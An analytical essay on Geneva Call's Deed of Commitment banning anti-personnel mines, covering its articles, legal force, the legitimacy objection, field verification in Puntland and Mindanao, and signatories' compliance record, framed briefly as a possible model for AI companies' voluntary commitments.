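# Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment as a Model for Binding Armed Groups and AI Companies

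## What is the Deed of Commitment, and in what sense does it bind?

Geneva Call is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that works with armed groups. These are organised groups, such as rebel movements and breakaway authorities, that operate outside effective state control and cannot become parties to treaties. Its main instrument is the Deed of Commitment, a standard text in which a group accepts a humanitarian rule and agrees to let outsiders check its compliance. The first deed, launched in 2000, bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. AI companies cannot join treaties either, and many of their safety promises are voluntary commitments, made publicly but not required by law. Whether the deed could serve as a model for them depends first on what kind of promise the deed is.

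### The gap in the Ottawa Treaty

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Only states can join it, so a rebel organisation cannot sign. Member states must punish breaches of the ban on territory under their jurisdiction or control, which means a rebel fighter who lays a mine may well commit a crime under national law.

That left out some of the heaviest users. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) cites Landmine Monitor, a research project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Between 1999 and 2009, the project identified mine use by armed groups in at least 28 countries, and alleged use by 21 governments. The FARC in Colombia and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka were probably the most extensive users, and some groups made their own mines. People in the Campaign concluded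 that anti-personnel mines would not disappear unless armed groups renounced them as well. Bongard and Somer, who both worked for Geneva Call, add that a group may not feel bound by rules it neither helped write nor formally accepted.

In 2000 the Swiss branch of the Campaign, with other national branches, held a conference called Engaging Non-State Actors in a Landmine Ban, which led to the creation of Geneva Call. Geneva Call's *About us* lists the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army as the first signatory, in 2001, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Philippines, commitment of non-state armed groups against anti-personnel landmines*, dates the signature of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Philippine rebel group, to 2000. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* lists four later deeds: on children (2010), sexual violence and gender discrimination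 (2012), health care (2018), and starvation and food insecurity (2021).

### The ten articles

Geneva Call's mines deed consists of a preamble, ten articles and blanks for the signing group's name, the place and the date. In the preamble, the group rejects the idea that a just cause excuses inhumane weapons. It also accepts that human rights and international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, "apply to and oblige all parties to armed conflicts".

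Article 1 bans devices that "effectively explode by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", so the test is what a device does, not what its maker intended. The ban covers homemade bombs with pressure plates and anti-vehicle mines that a person's weight can set off, but not charges that a fighter detonates by remote control. The Ottawa Treaty's definition is narrower. It is limited to mines "designed" to explode in this way, and it exempts anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices (fuses that fire when someone tries to lift or disarm the mine). The deed has no such exemption. It also forbids groups to keep any mines, whereas the treaty lets states keep a small number for training deminers. The deed is therefore stricter than the treaty on these points, although Bongard and Somer describe it as a mirror of states' obligations.

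Under Article 2, the group undertakes to destroy its stockpiles, clear mined land, help victims and warn civilians, and to cooperate with independent organisations that do this work. Under Article 3, it consents to inspection by Geneva Call and organisations associated with it for the purpose. They may visit "all areas where anti-personnel mines may be present", and the group must supply the information and reports they need. Because the consent is general, on paper Geneva Call need not negotiate each visit, though practice may differ.

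Article 4 requires the group's leadership to issue orders to its commanders and fighters, to train them, and to punish those who disobey. The article is meant to make the commitment reach fighters in the field, because a rebel leader's signature in Geneva is of little use if a unit hundreds of kilometres away has never heard of it.

In Article 5 the group treats the mine ban as one step in a broader commitment to humanitarian norms, which Bongard and Somer say gives Geneva Call a basis for raising other subjects later. Article 6 leaves the group's legal status unchanged. In Article 7 the group acknowledges that Geneva Call "may publicize our compliance or non-compliance". In Article 8 it agrees to encourage other armed groups to join. Under Article 9 the deed adds to or replaces any previous declaration by the group on mines. Under Article 10 the deed takes effect once the group has signed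 it and the government of the Republic and Canton of Geneva, the regional authority that keeps the signed deeds, has received it.

The deed lacks several provisions that a treaty lawyer would look for. Its signatories make the same kind of promise as states in the Ottawa Treaty, but the deed sets no deadlines. The treaty gives states four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their mined areas, with extensions possible for clearance. Geneva Call puts dates in a separate implementation plan, which sets a time for each measure, such as issuing orders or holding training. The deed also has no expiry date or withdrawal clause, and it has no provision for what happens when an armed group splits, merges, enters government or dissolves. It names no court or arbitrator to decide whether a breach has occurred.

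The deed also has no sanction except publicity, as Bongard and Somer confirm. Geneva Call can publicise a confirmed violation or a refusal to cooperate with monitoring, which is itself a breach.

### Who signs, and on what conditions

Three parties sign each deed. The group's political and military leaders sign as the party making the promise. Geneva Call countersigns as witness and "implementation partner", since it will help the group carry out its promise. The Canton of Geneva signs as custodian and keeps the document in its archives, but takes on no legal obligation. The ceremony takes place in the Alabama Room of Geneva's City Hall, where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864.

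A group must accept the whole deed as written, which is one reason groups usually sign only after long engagement with Geneva Call. Because every signatory has made the same promise, outsiders can compare signatories' conduct, and no group can negotiate an exemption from inspection. A group that wants its own wording can publish its own declaration, which Geneva Call sometimes treats as a first step. The rule against changes may be looser for some of the later deeds. Geneva Call's *Protecting children in armed conflict* (2023) includes a clause that allows reservations (statements by which a party exempts itself from part of a text) if they are consistent with the deed's purpose and with humanitarian law. The mines deed has no such clause.

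Geneva Call also turns some willing groups away. It treats two of its criteria as essential. The group must have a clear chain of command through which orders reach every level, and Geneva Call's staff must have direct and unimpeded access to the territory the group controls. If either is lacking, Geneva Call continues the dialogue but does not let the group sign. Signatories are therefore a selected sample that excludes disorganised and inaccessible groups, which matters when interpreting their record.

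### What binds an armed group without a signature

Armed groups have some legal obligations whether or not they sign anything. Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applies to "each Party" to a civil war. It prohibits murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a fair trial, and it requires care for the wounded. Additional Protocol II of 1977 goes further, but it covers only fighting with groups that are under responsible command and hold enough territory to apply its rules, which is close to Geneva Call's own two conditions. Customary law also binds armed groups. It develops from consistent practice that states accept as law. Bongard and Somer report that a 2005 ICRC study found at least 140 customary rules governing the conduct of armed groups.

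In 2004 the Appeals Chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone called it "well settled" that humanitarian law binds all parties to an armed conflict, even though only states can join treaties. *Incentivizing Armed Non-State Actors to Comply with the Law* (Hafen, 2016) starts from the premise that international law usually binds states and seldom reaches armed groups. This is a fair description of who may sign treaties, but it understates the reach of humanitarian law.

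There is much less agreement on why it binds them. In *The Rights and Responsibilities of Armed Non-State Actors* (2010), Andrew Clapham thinks the question is worth asking because some answers will persuade armed groups better than others. *'Yes, I Do'* (Bellal and Heffes, 2018) sets out the main theories. Under one, a state that ratifies a treaty legislates for everyone in its territory, including rebels. Under another, a group that claims to represent the country inherits the country's obligations. Under both theories, rebels must obey the rules because their enemy accepted them, whether or not the rebels agreed.

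Other theories rely partly on the group's own consent. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued that Protocol II could bind rebels, as a treaty can bind an outside state, if the treaty's members intend to bind them and the rebels accept. On this view a public declaration is evidence of acceptance. Bellal and Heffes support another theory, in which the practice and statements of armed groups help to form customary law, though they concede that this is a minority position. They report an objection from the legal scholar Katharine Fortin that armed groups are short-lived, so future rebels may feel no more attached to rules because earlier rebels helped to make them.

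### What the deed adds

A signatory promises more than this existing law requires. General humanitarian law restricts the use of mines and other indiscriminate weapons, but the duty to give up mines altogether comes from the Ottawa Treaty, which does not apply to armed groups directly. The deed adds that duty, along with inspection. Bongard and Somer point out that neither Common Article 3 nor Protocol II provides for monitoring. The later deeds are closer to existing law. The ICRC's *Geneva Call and the APCLS, Deed of Commitment on Health Care* describes the deeds as renouncing certain methods of warfare or accepting positive obligations "mirrored" in humanitarian law.

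The addition may have legal force as a unilateral declaration, a promise made by one party alone. Geneva Call and the ICRC both classify the deed this way, and Geneva Call denies that it is an agreement between the signatories. A state's unilateral declaration can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself in law by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The promise was binding because France intended to be bound, and no other state had to accept it or give anything in return. A text in which a group "hereby solemnly commit[s]" itself seems to meet that test. But the Court was ruling on the statements of a state, and applying the rule to a rebel army requires a further argument.

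The San José Agreement of 1990, which Clapham (2006) discusses in *Human rights obligations of non-state actors in conflict situations*, has a firmer legal footing than the deed. In it, the government of El Salvador and the FMLN rebels both promised to respect human rights. A representative of the UN Secretary-General also signed, and the UN was to monitor compliance. Clapham takes these facts to suggest that international law governed the agreement. The deed has no UN signature, and the other party is a private organisation rather than a government. It is kept in a cantonal archive.

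Lawyers have accordingly described the deed in cautious terms. Clapham (2006), in *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors*, discusses it under a heading that calls the commitment "a Step towards Recognizing the Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors". This fits the book's wider thesis that such obligations already exist and need acknowledging. The preamble helps his case, because many humanitarian lawyers hold that human rights law binds only governments, while every signatory of the mines deed has declared that it is bound too. A more recent article, *Protecting the environment during non-international armed conflict*, proposes a new deed on environmental harm and calls deeds of commitment "a form of soft law", meaning written standards that guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves.

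Clapham noted in 2010 that the relevant international courts take cases only against states or individuals, so none could hear a claim that an armed group had broken its deed. He warns against inferring that groups have no obligations, and he is right that a duty can exist without a court. Still, a signatory that lays mines again faces questions from Geneva Call, which may also report the violation publicly, but it does not face a lawsuit. The deed is binding chiefly in the sense that the group's leaders have publicly signed a statement of exactly what the group will not do and who may inspect its compliance.

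Supporters think this matters more than it sounds, because a group may respect a rule it regards as its own, which they call "ownership". ODI's *Inviting non-state armed groups to the table*, a brief from a London think tank, refers to decades of experience and "some evidence" that ownership can be an important factor in compliance. Clapham quotes preliminary research from 2000 suggesting that written codes of conduct encourage armed groups to respect human rights. Both statements are rightly hedged, because groups that write codes or sign deeds may already be inclined to restraint, and comparing signers with non-signers cannot easily separate that inclination from the effect of signing.

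### The legitimacy objection

Governments have a different worry, that merely inviting a rebel movement to sign gives it standing. Clapham explains that when a government admits humanitarian law applies to a rebellion, it seems to admit that it has lost some control and to raise the rebels' status. Many governments therefore prefer to speak of criminals and terrorists. Rebels, however, often welcome the language of armed conflict because it gives them a kind of recognition.

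Turkey made the complaint publicly after the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought the Turkish state since the 1980s, signed the mines deed in 2006. At a meeting of the Ottawa Treaty's members, Turkey objected that Geneva Call had concluded the deed without its knowledge or consent, and called this "inappropriate and unacceptable". Geneva Call said it had informed Turkey. Turkey also refused to let Geneva Call enter the country for verification missions, the field visits that investigate an alleged breach. A state can therefore block inspections on its territory even when the signatory has agreed to them.

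In the United States the objection became part of constitutional law. It is a crime there to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to a group the government has designated a foreign terrorist organisation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to teach PKK members to use humanitarian and international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid this. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and gives it legitimacy, which helps it recruit and raise money. He added that such help would probably anger allies such as Turkey. Justice Breyer replied in dissent that the legitimacy argument has no natural limit, since speaking in a group's favour without any contact with it may also legitimate it.

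The ruling exposed some of Geneva Call's work to prosecution under American law, because Geneva Call trains armed groups in humanitarian law and the PKK was on the American list. Geneva Call was not a party to the case, and the judgment does not concern deeds. Geneva Call's president at the time, Élisabeth Decrey Warner, said the decision would hurt civilians caught in wars, and asked how anyone could start peace talks without the right to speak to both sides.

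Geneva Call's formal reply is Article 6 of the deed, which borrows from Common Article 3, where states agreed in 1949 that applying humanitarian rules to rebels would not change the rebels' legal status. Geneva Call repeats that signing neither alters a group's status nor legitimises it. Clapham supports the legal part of this in his book, arguing that obligations limit what a group may do and entitle it to nothing, and that since the Nuremberg trials nobody can suppose that having duties under international law is a mark of decency. He adds that a gain in legitimacy in observers' eyes would be hard to demonstrate empirically, but allows that there may be "a problem of perception".

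That concession is significant because Turkey and the Supreme Court were concerned with perception, and Geneva Call's own ceremony relies on it. Signing in the room where the first Geneva Convention was adopted is an honour for a rebel delegation, whatever its status under Article 6, and presumably part of what makes signing attractive. How much this troubles a government seems to depend on its relations with the group. Burundi's ambassador to Switzerland attended when a Burundian rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, signed in December 2003. The ICRC quotes Jesus Domingo, a Philippine foreign affairs official, as saying of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front's deed that the government "encouraged it and applauded it".

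## How does Geneva Call check whether a signatory keeps its word?

Geneva Call collects reports from signatories, gathers information from third parties and sends its own staff into the field. All three depend on Article 3 of the deed, in which signatories consent to inspection. Geneva Call staff members Bongard and Somer give the fullest figures, which cover the 41 groups that had signed the mines deed by February 2012.

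### Reports from signatories

Article 3 does not set a format or timetable for reports. Groups send letters and emails, brief Geneva Call staff by telephone or in person, and speak at meetings of signatories, which Geneva Call held in 2004 and 2009. In 2004 it also introduced a standard form, modelled on the one states fill in under the Ottawa Treaty. The form covers possible violations, the group's orders and punishments, the number and type of mines in stock, and progress in destroying and clearing mines. Staff compile the answers, ask for missing details and make recommendations.

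Bongard and Somer count 38 of the 41 signatories, or 93 per cent, as having reported. The other three dissolved soon after signing. Among members of the Ottawa Treaty, 155 of 156 had submitted their first report, but only 54 to 79 per cent sent the compulsory update in any given year. The comparison favours the armed groups, because a state must file a detailed report every year, while Geneva Call accepted much less formal reports from groups. A progress report by Geneva Call (2007) counted 29 of the 34 signatories at that time as having reported, but only 14 had completed the standard form.

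The reports also varied in content. Five groups could not or would not account for their stockpiles. The Polisario Front, the independence movement in Western Sahara, destroyed more than 3,000 mines without disclosing how many it owned. In Somalia, a faction called the SNF first declared 200 mines, then thousands of items, including other explosives, after collecting weapons from militias and private individuals. Its leaders apparently had not known what their own side held, so they could not have reported it accurately on any form.

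### Information from third parties

Allegations of a breach usually come from outside sources, including Landmine Monitor's researchers, mine-clearance organisations, UN agencies, ceasefire monitors, journalists and governments. When Geneva Call receives one, it asks the signatory for an explanation and consults other sources at the same time. By early 2012 Geneva Call had put allegations to six signatories. All six replied, four of them after an internal investigation.

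Third parties can sometimes settle a case without a visit. In 2004 one told Geneva Call of a mine incident in Sool, a region that the Somali authorities of Puntland and Somaliland both claim. Puntland's mine action centre investigated and concluded that the mine dated from the late 1980s, and international clearance organisations agreed. In 2006 a reliable source established that a Somali militia had laid anti-vehicle mines around the airstrip at Jowhar. The deed allows such mines unless a person can set them off.

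But where only a few organisations work, an armed group can easily guess who talked, so some organisations withhold details to protect their staff. Local organisations may also favour one side. Press reports often leave out how a device was triggered, which determines whether it was banned, so Geneva Call has trained journalists in some countries to report it.

Some allegations remain unresolved. Geneva Call's *Reducing the Threat and Socioeconomic Impact of landmines*, a funding proposal for 2011 to 2014, describes one against the National Socialist Council of Nagalim, a separatist group in India. The group sent a delegation to Geneva in 2009, denied laying mines and blamed its enemies. Geneva Call could not determine who was right without a field visit, but it decided not to request a verification mission because the allegation concerned one incident and came from one source.

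### Field missions

Most visits are routine. Staff, often accompanied by mine-clearance specialists, watch a group destroy its mine stocks, train its fighters or review its progress. Geneva Call reserves verification missions for credible allegations of a serious breach that third parties cannot resolve. On these missions, investigators put the allegations to the group, examine the site if they can reach it, and interview victims and witnesses.

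By early 2012 Geneva Call had visited 29 of the 41 signatories. Of the other twelve, seven had dissolved soon after signing, and states had denied Geneva Call access to five. Bongard and Somer report that no signatory ever refused to receive a delegation, but that routine visits did not always include an inspection of weapons stocks. The 2007 progress report also records that the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army kept mine-clearance organisations away from front-line minefields.

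Verification missions are much rarer. Geneva Call had carried out three: one in Puntland in 2007 and two on the Philippine island of Mindanao, in 2002 and 2009.

Even so, Geneva Call had sent three missions, while the members of the Ottawa Treaty had sent none as of early 2012. Under Article 8 of the treaty, a state that suspects another must first request clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If it gets no satisfactory answer within 28 days, it can take the matter to a meeting of the members, who can decide by majority vote to send a fact-finding mission. No state had formally invoked the article by then, despite credible allegations against several members. Bongard and Somer cite Trevor Findlay, who has written on the treaty's verification system. He argues that any request for a mission is bound to look politically inflammatory because the treaty has no routine inspections. Geneva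 Call's staff already visit signatories and can investigate without a vote.

Clapham wrote in 2006 that the deed could become better than the treaty at detecting breaches. He sat on Geneva Call's board at the time, as Bongard and Somer disclose. His claim is plausible on paper, but each system has a different weakness. Under the treaty, an accused state must admit a mission once the members have voted for it, but the state may shield sensitive sites and information. Geneva Call can start an investigation whenever it likes, but it usually has to cross the territory of a government that has made no commitment to it.

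### Puntland, 2006–2008

Puntland, a self-governing region in north-east Somalia, signed the deed in 2002. In November 2006 the UN Monitoring Group on Somalia, which monitored the arms embargo, reported that Ethiopia had delivered 180 anti-personnel mines and 340 mines of unspecified type to the Puntland authorities. Puntland was then preparing to fight the Islamic Courts Union, which controlled most of southern and central Somalia.

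Puntland and Ethiopia denied the delivery. Geneva Call asked the Monitoring Group for its sources and the types of mine, but received neither. Other organisations working in Somalia could neither confirm nor rule out the shipment, though some doubted other claims in the same report. Nobody had reported anti-personnel mines in the fighting of late 2006. Geneva Call still thought the allegation serious and detailed enough to investigate on site.

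Geneva Call's team arrived in July 2007, about eight months after the allegation. Insecurity and an unsuccessful search for specialists who could destroy mines during the same trip had delayed it. The team included an ammunition expert and staff of Puntland's own mine action centre. The commander of Puntland's forces denied having acquired new mines and opened several military camps that the Monitoring Group had named. At Galkayo the inspectors found twelve anti-vehicle mines and a large quantity of dangerous abandoned ammunition, but nothing that the deed bans. At Garowe they found 48 anti-personnel mines, the same 48 that Puntland had declared in 2004. Geneva Call concluded that it had no evidence of a violation.

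That conclusion is fair, but it does not clear Puntland. Anti-personnel mines are small and portable, and 180 of them could have been moved in eight months. The inspectors had also seen only part of what Puntland held, and the authorities promised during the visit to complete an inventory of all their camps. The Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance organisation, destroyed the 48 declared mines with Puntland's mine action centre in July 2008. The two organisations later destroyed another 460 anti-personnel mines, almost ten times the declared number. Bongard and Somer do not say where these came from, so they may or may not have been in official stores in 2007.

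The visit did get mines destroyed, six years after Puntland had promised to give them up. The deed allowed that delay because it set no deadlines.

Ethiopia, the alleged supplier, was a party to the Ottawa Treaty and faced much less scrutiny. Two successive presidents of the treaty members' annual meeting wrote to the Monitoring Group and received no answer, and the members sent no mission. By April 2007, Ethiopia had not submitted even its first transparency report, due in November 2005 (Human Rights Watch, 2007).

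### Mindanao, 2002

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) fought the Philippine government for independence and later for autonomy. It signed the deed on 27 March 2000. The *MILF Case Study*, which examines the group's record on humanitarian law, reports that six days earlier the MILF had issued its own policy, which banned only the indiscriminate use of mines and restricted other uses. The deed required a total ban, and this difference soon caused trouble.

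In 2000 and 2001 the Philippine army accused the MILF of planting improvised mines around its camps. The MILF suggested that unexploded army munitions might be to blame and called for an independent investigation. Throughout 2001 the defence ministry told Geneva Call that a mission was welcome but inadvisable for security reasons. Money was also short. A six-member team led by a retired Indian general arrived in April 2002, but last-minute restrictions kept its foreign members, including the technical expert, out of Mindanao. Two Filipino members met the MILF's military chief in his camp, and the full team met other MILF representatives near Manila.

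The MILF admitted using "string-pulled" devices to defend its camps. It believed that the deed allowed them because a fighter who pulls a string decides when the charge explodes, as with a remote control. It also defended setting them as tripwires in areas where it had warned civilians. The team disagreed, holding that only electronic firing counted as command detonation and that a string left behind after a retreat could set off the device if someone walked into it. The MILF agreed to stop using such devices and signed a reworded deed that made the point clearer.

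The title of Geneva Call's *New humanitarian mechanism for rebel groups successfully tested in the Philippines* (2002) overstates the result, since the investigators did not inspect any incident sites. They did obtain an admission and a promise to stop. Geneva Call now explains the technical terms to military commanders before a group signs.

### Mindanao, 2009

New allegations followed in August 2008, when fighting flared up after an agreement on territory collapsed. Over the next nine months Geneva Call identified more than 20 alleged instances of mine use by the MILF, most of them reported by government sources. It passed details to the MILF, which denied involvement in some incidents and said the weapons in others were not banned. Most residents had fled, so there were few independent witnesses.

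The MILF quickly agreed to a verification mission. The government took longer, and gave final clearance only after both sides had suspended military operations in July 2009. The team worked in Mindanao from 17 to 26 November. Chris Rush of Geneva Call led it, with Eric David, a professor of international law in Brussels, and a technical specialist from the Mines Advisory Group. Its terms of reference set out a test in three parts:

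1. Had anyone used anti-personnel mines during the period?
2. If so, was the MILF responsible?
3. If it was, did its commanders know, or should they have known?

The team visited sites, inspected recovered devices and interviewed witnesses. Government and MILF representatives escorted the team for security, which may have made some witnesses more guarded.

On the first question, Bongard and Somer report that the team confirmed mine use in two incidents and found it probable in another. Geneva Call's summary of the findings is more exact. The team examined two series of incidents and two single incidents. It confirmed mine use in both series, thought it "more likely than not" in one single incident, and ruled it out in the other. All the confirmed cases involved improvised devices that the victim had set off.

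The second question, who was responsible, was harder to answer because several armed groups operated in the area and more than a year had passed since the first allegations. For one of the two series, the team found "substantial grounds for concluding that there may have been such involvement" by the MILF, and it reached a similar view of the probable case, but it could not establish responsibility definitively in either. It found no evidence that the MILF's leaders had known of or condoned any mine use.

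Neither side was fully satisfied. In a case study that Hickey and Schladt prepared for the ICRC, a Philippine official says the military would have liked firmer conclusions, and Rush says the MILF was disappointed not to be cleared. The result was still useful because the team recommended that the MILF write the mine ban into its code of conduct, and the MILF did so in June 2010 through its General Order No. 3. Geneva Call then helped the MILF explain the order to fighters.

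Bongard and Somer write that Geneva Call found no conclusive evidence that any signatory had used, produced, acquired or transferred mines, "except in one case", and refer the reader to their account of Mindanao. The exception must be the string-pulled devices of 2002, which the MILF admitted using and the team judged to be banned, because the 2009 investigation ended, by their own account, without a finding of violation. Geneva Call attributed the 2002 case to a misunderstanding of the deed. That is plausible for a device that a fighter sets off by pulling a string, but less so for a tripwire, which the victim sets off.

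### Obstacles to verification

Bongard and Somer see host governments as the main obstacle. Turkey refused access, so Geneva Call had to depend on preliminary inquiries by local partners. India denied its staff visas and travel permits. In 2003 Bangladesh was uneasy about letting Geneva Call staff into a border area to help a signatory destroy its mine stocks, because it feared harming relations with a neighbouring country. When a government blocks access, Geneva Call looks for other independent monitors and asks the signatory for stricter reports with photographs, though photographs can show only that a group destroyed some mines, not that it kept none.

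War can also block access where no government does. In November 2006, a security incident in Somalia prevented staff from inspecting mines that the SNF had collected. Lack of money also limits monitoring. Geneva Call needed more than a year to raise the funds for its first follow-up visit to the Somali signatories, and road travel there required an expensive armed escort. Its proposal for 2011 to 2014 requested 627,484 Australian dollars, about 209,000 a year, for its mine work across Asia and the Pacific. The region had eight active signatories and 17 more groups in talks, and Geneva Call had no field offices. Bongard and Somer also concede that Geneva Call had limited expertise in fact-finding.

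A promise not to lay mines is easier to check than a promise not to stockpile or transfer them, because laying mines tends to leave evidence, such as injuries and the devices themselves. Investigators must still work out how a device was triggered, when it was laid and who laid it. Hidden stocks and secret deliveries leave far less evidence, and many groups can make mines from explosives that are easy to obtain. Delay also makes checking harder. After the 2009 mission, Geneva Call's president, Decrey Warner, said the year spent on arrangements had damaged the evidence, and she asked for faster inquiries in future.

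### What happens after a breach

Bongard and Somer describe a fairly open procedure in which Geneva Call presents the results of a verification mission to the group, discusses corrective measures and then publishes the findings. If the group is responsible for a violation and refuses to correct itself, Geneva Call may denounce it publicly as a last resort.

Geneva Call now describes a more discreet process. Staff look into an alleged violation through various channels and confidential talks with the group. If they confirm it, they urge the group's leaders to put it right. Geneva Call would consider suspending the dialogue, reporting the violation publicly and possibly repudiating the deed only if the group persisted in serious violations, consistently refused to address them, and everything else had failed. Geneva Call says that this "has never occurred".

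The two accounts can both be true, since one concerns rare verification missions and the other concerns violations in general. Publication was not automatic in 2009 either. Geneva Call announced that it would give the findings first to the MILF, with a summary for the government, and would decide on wider release "after consultation". It released the main findings in March 2010 and a full report later that year. At the signatories' meetings, some armed groups' delegates proposed tougher treatment of violators, such as public condemnation by fellow signatories or exclusion from the deed. Others preferred to help violators with the difficulties that led to the breach.

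An outsider therefore cannot infer much from the absence of a public denunciation, because the group may be complying or Geneva Call may be discussing a violation with it in private. The signatories' own reports were little help either, at least in early 2012. Geneva Call planned to release the completed forms but had published only summaries, whereas anyone could read states' reports in a UN database. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts nine comprehensive reviews of existing commitments that year, on all subjects and not just mines, and eight confidential sessions in which staff gave armed groups feedback on their compliance. These figures show that monitoring continues, but not which groups kept their promises.

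The practical reason for confidentiality is that a group expecting public exposure may stop talking to Geneva Call or close its camps to monitors. In 2002 Geneva Call could confirm the MILF's violation only because the group's leaders admitted it.

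## Have the armed groups that signed given up mines?

Most signatories seem to have kept their promise. By early 2012 Geneva Call had established only one violation, involving the MILF's string-pulled devices. In Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017), its legal adviser Carla Ruta said signatories had "mainly respected their commitments". But nearly all of this record comes from Geneva Call, which runs the deed. About half of the early signatories had no known history of using mines, and many ceased to exist as armed groups within a few years.

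### How many signed, and how many remain

Thirty-four groups signed the mines deed between March 2000 and October 2007. The total reached 41 by February 2012 and 49 by September 2017. Geneva Call says more than 60 groups have signed at least one of its five deeds.

Many signatories no longer exist as armed groups. In its 2007 progress report, Geneva Call had stopped counting 13 of the first 34 as armed groups. Four had entered government: the CNDD-FDD in Burundi, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A) and the two Kurdish administrations in northern Iraq. The other nine had dissolved or abandoned armed struggle. According to Bongard and Somer, 19 of the 41 signatories were no longer active by February 2012, leaving 22.

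The total also gives very unequal groups the same weight. Seventeen of the first 34 signatories were Somali factions, and 16 of those signed in November 2002. Two factions of one militia, the Rahanweyn Resistance Army, count separately. The SPLM/A, whose leaders went on to govern South Sudan, counts the same as Banadiri, a Somali faction that was gone by 2007.

### The selection problem

Sixteen of the first 34 signatories had used anti-personnel mines or similar homemade devices before they signed, or faced allegations that they had. Geneva Call listed no such history for the other 18. If those 18 laid no mines after signing, that is weak evidence that the deed works, since they might have laid none without it.

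Comparing signatories with non-signatories can make the deed look effective even if it has no effect. Suppose 50 armed groups lay mines and 50 do not. Groups that do not lay mines give up little by signing, so 40 of them sign, but only 10 of the mine-laying groups do. If signing changes no group's behaviour, 10 of the 50 signatories (20 per cent) will still lay mines, compared with 40 of the 50 non-signatories (80 per cent).

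A fairer test would compare the share of groups that stopped using mines over the same years among the ten users that signed and the 40 that did not. Even that would not show whether signing caused groups to stop, because leaders who have already decided to stop may sign for that reason. The MILF, for instance, issued its own restrictions on mines six days before it signed.

Few real signatories would qualify for such a test. Six of the 16 known or alleged mine users had entered government, dissolved or stopped fighting by late 2007. That left ten: the MILF, the PKK, the Polisario Front, Puntland, the Chin National Front and the Lahu Democratic Front in Myanmar, and four Somali factions. One of these ten committed the only violation that Geneva Call has established.

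Some groups that never signed also changed their policies. Geneva Call counted nine that had promised to ban or limit mines, either on their own or in a ceasefire agreement. The ELN, a Colombian guerrilla army, told Geneva Call in 2003 that it would not sign but was willing to look for ways to reduce harm to civilians. In January 2005 it announced that it had cleared mines from a 15-kilometre stretch of road. Later that year it published a policy of mapping its minefields, warning local people and removing mines that no longer served a military purpose. In Nepal, the Maoist rebels agreed not to use mines in their ceasefire with the government in May 2006.

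Geneva Call attributes these nine promises partly to its own efforts and those of its partners. If that is right, persuasion can work without a signature, which makes it harder to tell what the signature adds. But most of the nine promised less than the deed requires, and none accepted its inspection clause.

### Costly acts after signing

Better evidence comes from signatories that gave up usable weapons no treaty obliged them to surrender. Bongard and Somer report that by February 2012 signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled anti-personnel mines, along with thousands of homemade devices and abandoned munitions. The number of mines is modest by world standards, since the Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) gives a figure of 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025 alone.

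The Polisario Front is the clearest case. *Engaging Armed Non-state Actors in a Landmine Ban* (Bongard, 2008) records that it signed in November 2005 and destroyed more than 3,300 mines in 2007. It blew up its last 2,485 declared mines in January 2019, which Geneva Call says brought the total to 20,493. That it kept destroying mines for more than a decade makes it unlikely that it signed only for show.

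The case has limits. The Polisario took over 13 years to destroy its stockpile, while the Ottawa Treaty gives states four. It had observed a ceasefire with Morocco since 1991, so it had less immediate use for the mines than a group under attack would have had. And because it had not disclosed how many mines it owned, outsiders can confirm what it destroyed but not that nothing remained. When the ceasefire collapsed in November 2020, the Polisario returned to war without a stockpile it would otherwise have had, according to the official figures.

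Destroying a stockpile also means less when a group can make more mines, and a group that makes them as needed can truthfully report having no stockpile. Geneva Call listed five signatories that had produced mines or were alleged to have done so: the MILF, the PKK, the Chin National Front and the two Kurdish administrations in Iraq. Of these, only the Chin National Front was among the 14 signatories that reported holding a stockpile when they signed.

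Bongard wrote in 2008 that a few other signatories had not begun destroying their stocks of mines, and that some leaders had trouble getting their fighters to obey every obligation. He blamed the delays partly on a shortage of money and technical help, since many groups lack the equipment and trained people needed to destroy mines safely.

Some signatories helped bring states into the Ottawa Treaty. According to Bongard, the SPLM/A's signature in 2001 was a key consideration when Sudan ratified the treaty two years later. A government gives up mines more readily if the rebels it is fighting have already done so. Kurdish officials from the two Iraqi signatories joined the national government after 2003 and urged it to join the treaty, which it did in 2007. When South Sudan became independent in 2011, its SPLM-led government joined within months as the treaty's 158th member, according to Geneva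 Call's *South Sudan*.

These states also had other reasons to join, including pressure from donors and the wider campaign. But South Sudan's leaders renewed their promise, with treaty deadlines attached, after they had won a state and no longer needed Geneva Call to receive them, so the promise is hard to dismiss as a rebel movement's publicity.

### What outside monitors have found

Geneva Call's own reviews are not independent. Its 2007 report drew on an internal assessment by Bongard, who interviewed about 40 people from governments, armed groups, UN agencies and other organisations and received 18 written replies. Italy, Switzerland and the UN's mine action service supported the work. Interviewing partners is a reasonable way to learn what they think of Geneva Call, but it does not measure how many mines the signatories laid.

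Landmine Monitor, which records mine use by country, has no stake in the deed's success, although the campaign behind the Monitor helped to create Geneva Call. In 2010–2011 it confirmed use by armed groups in four countries, the lowest number since 1999, according to Bongard and Somer. Its 2024 edition counted at least five, as Human Rights Watch reported. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) then listed 13: ten members of the Ottawa Treaty, most of them in West and Central Africa, plus India, Myanmar and Pakistan. The number is clearly above its 2011 low, though part of the jump may come from better reporting in the Sahel rather than new use.

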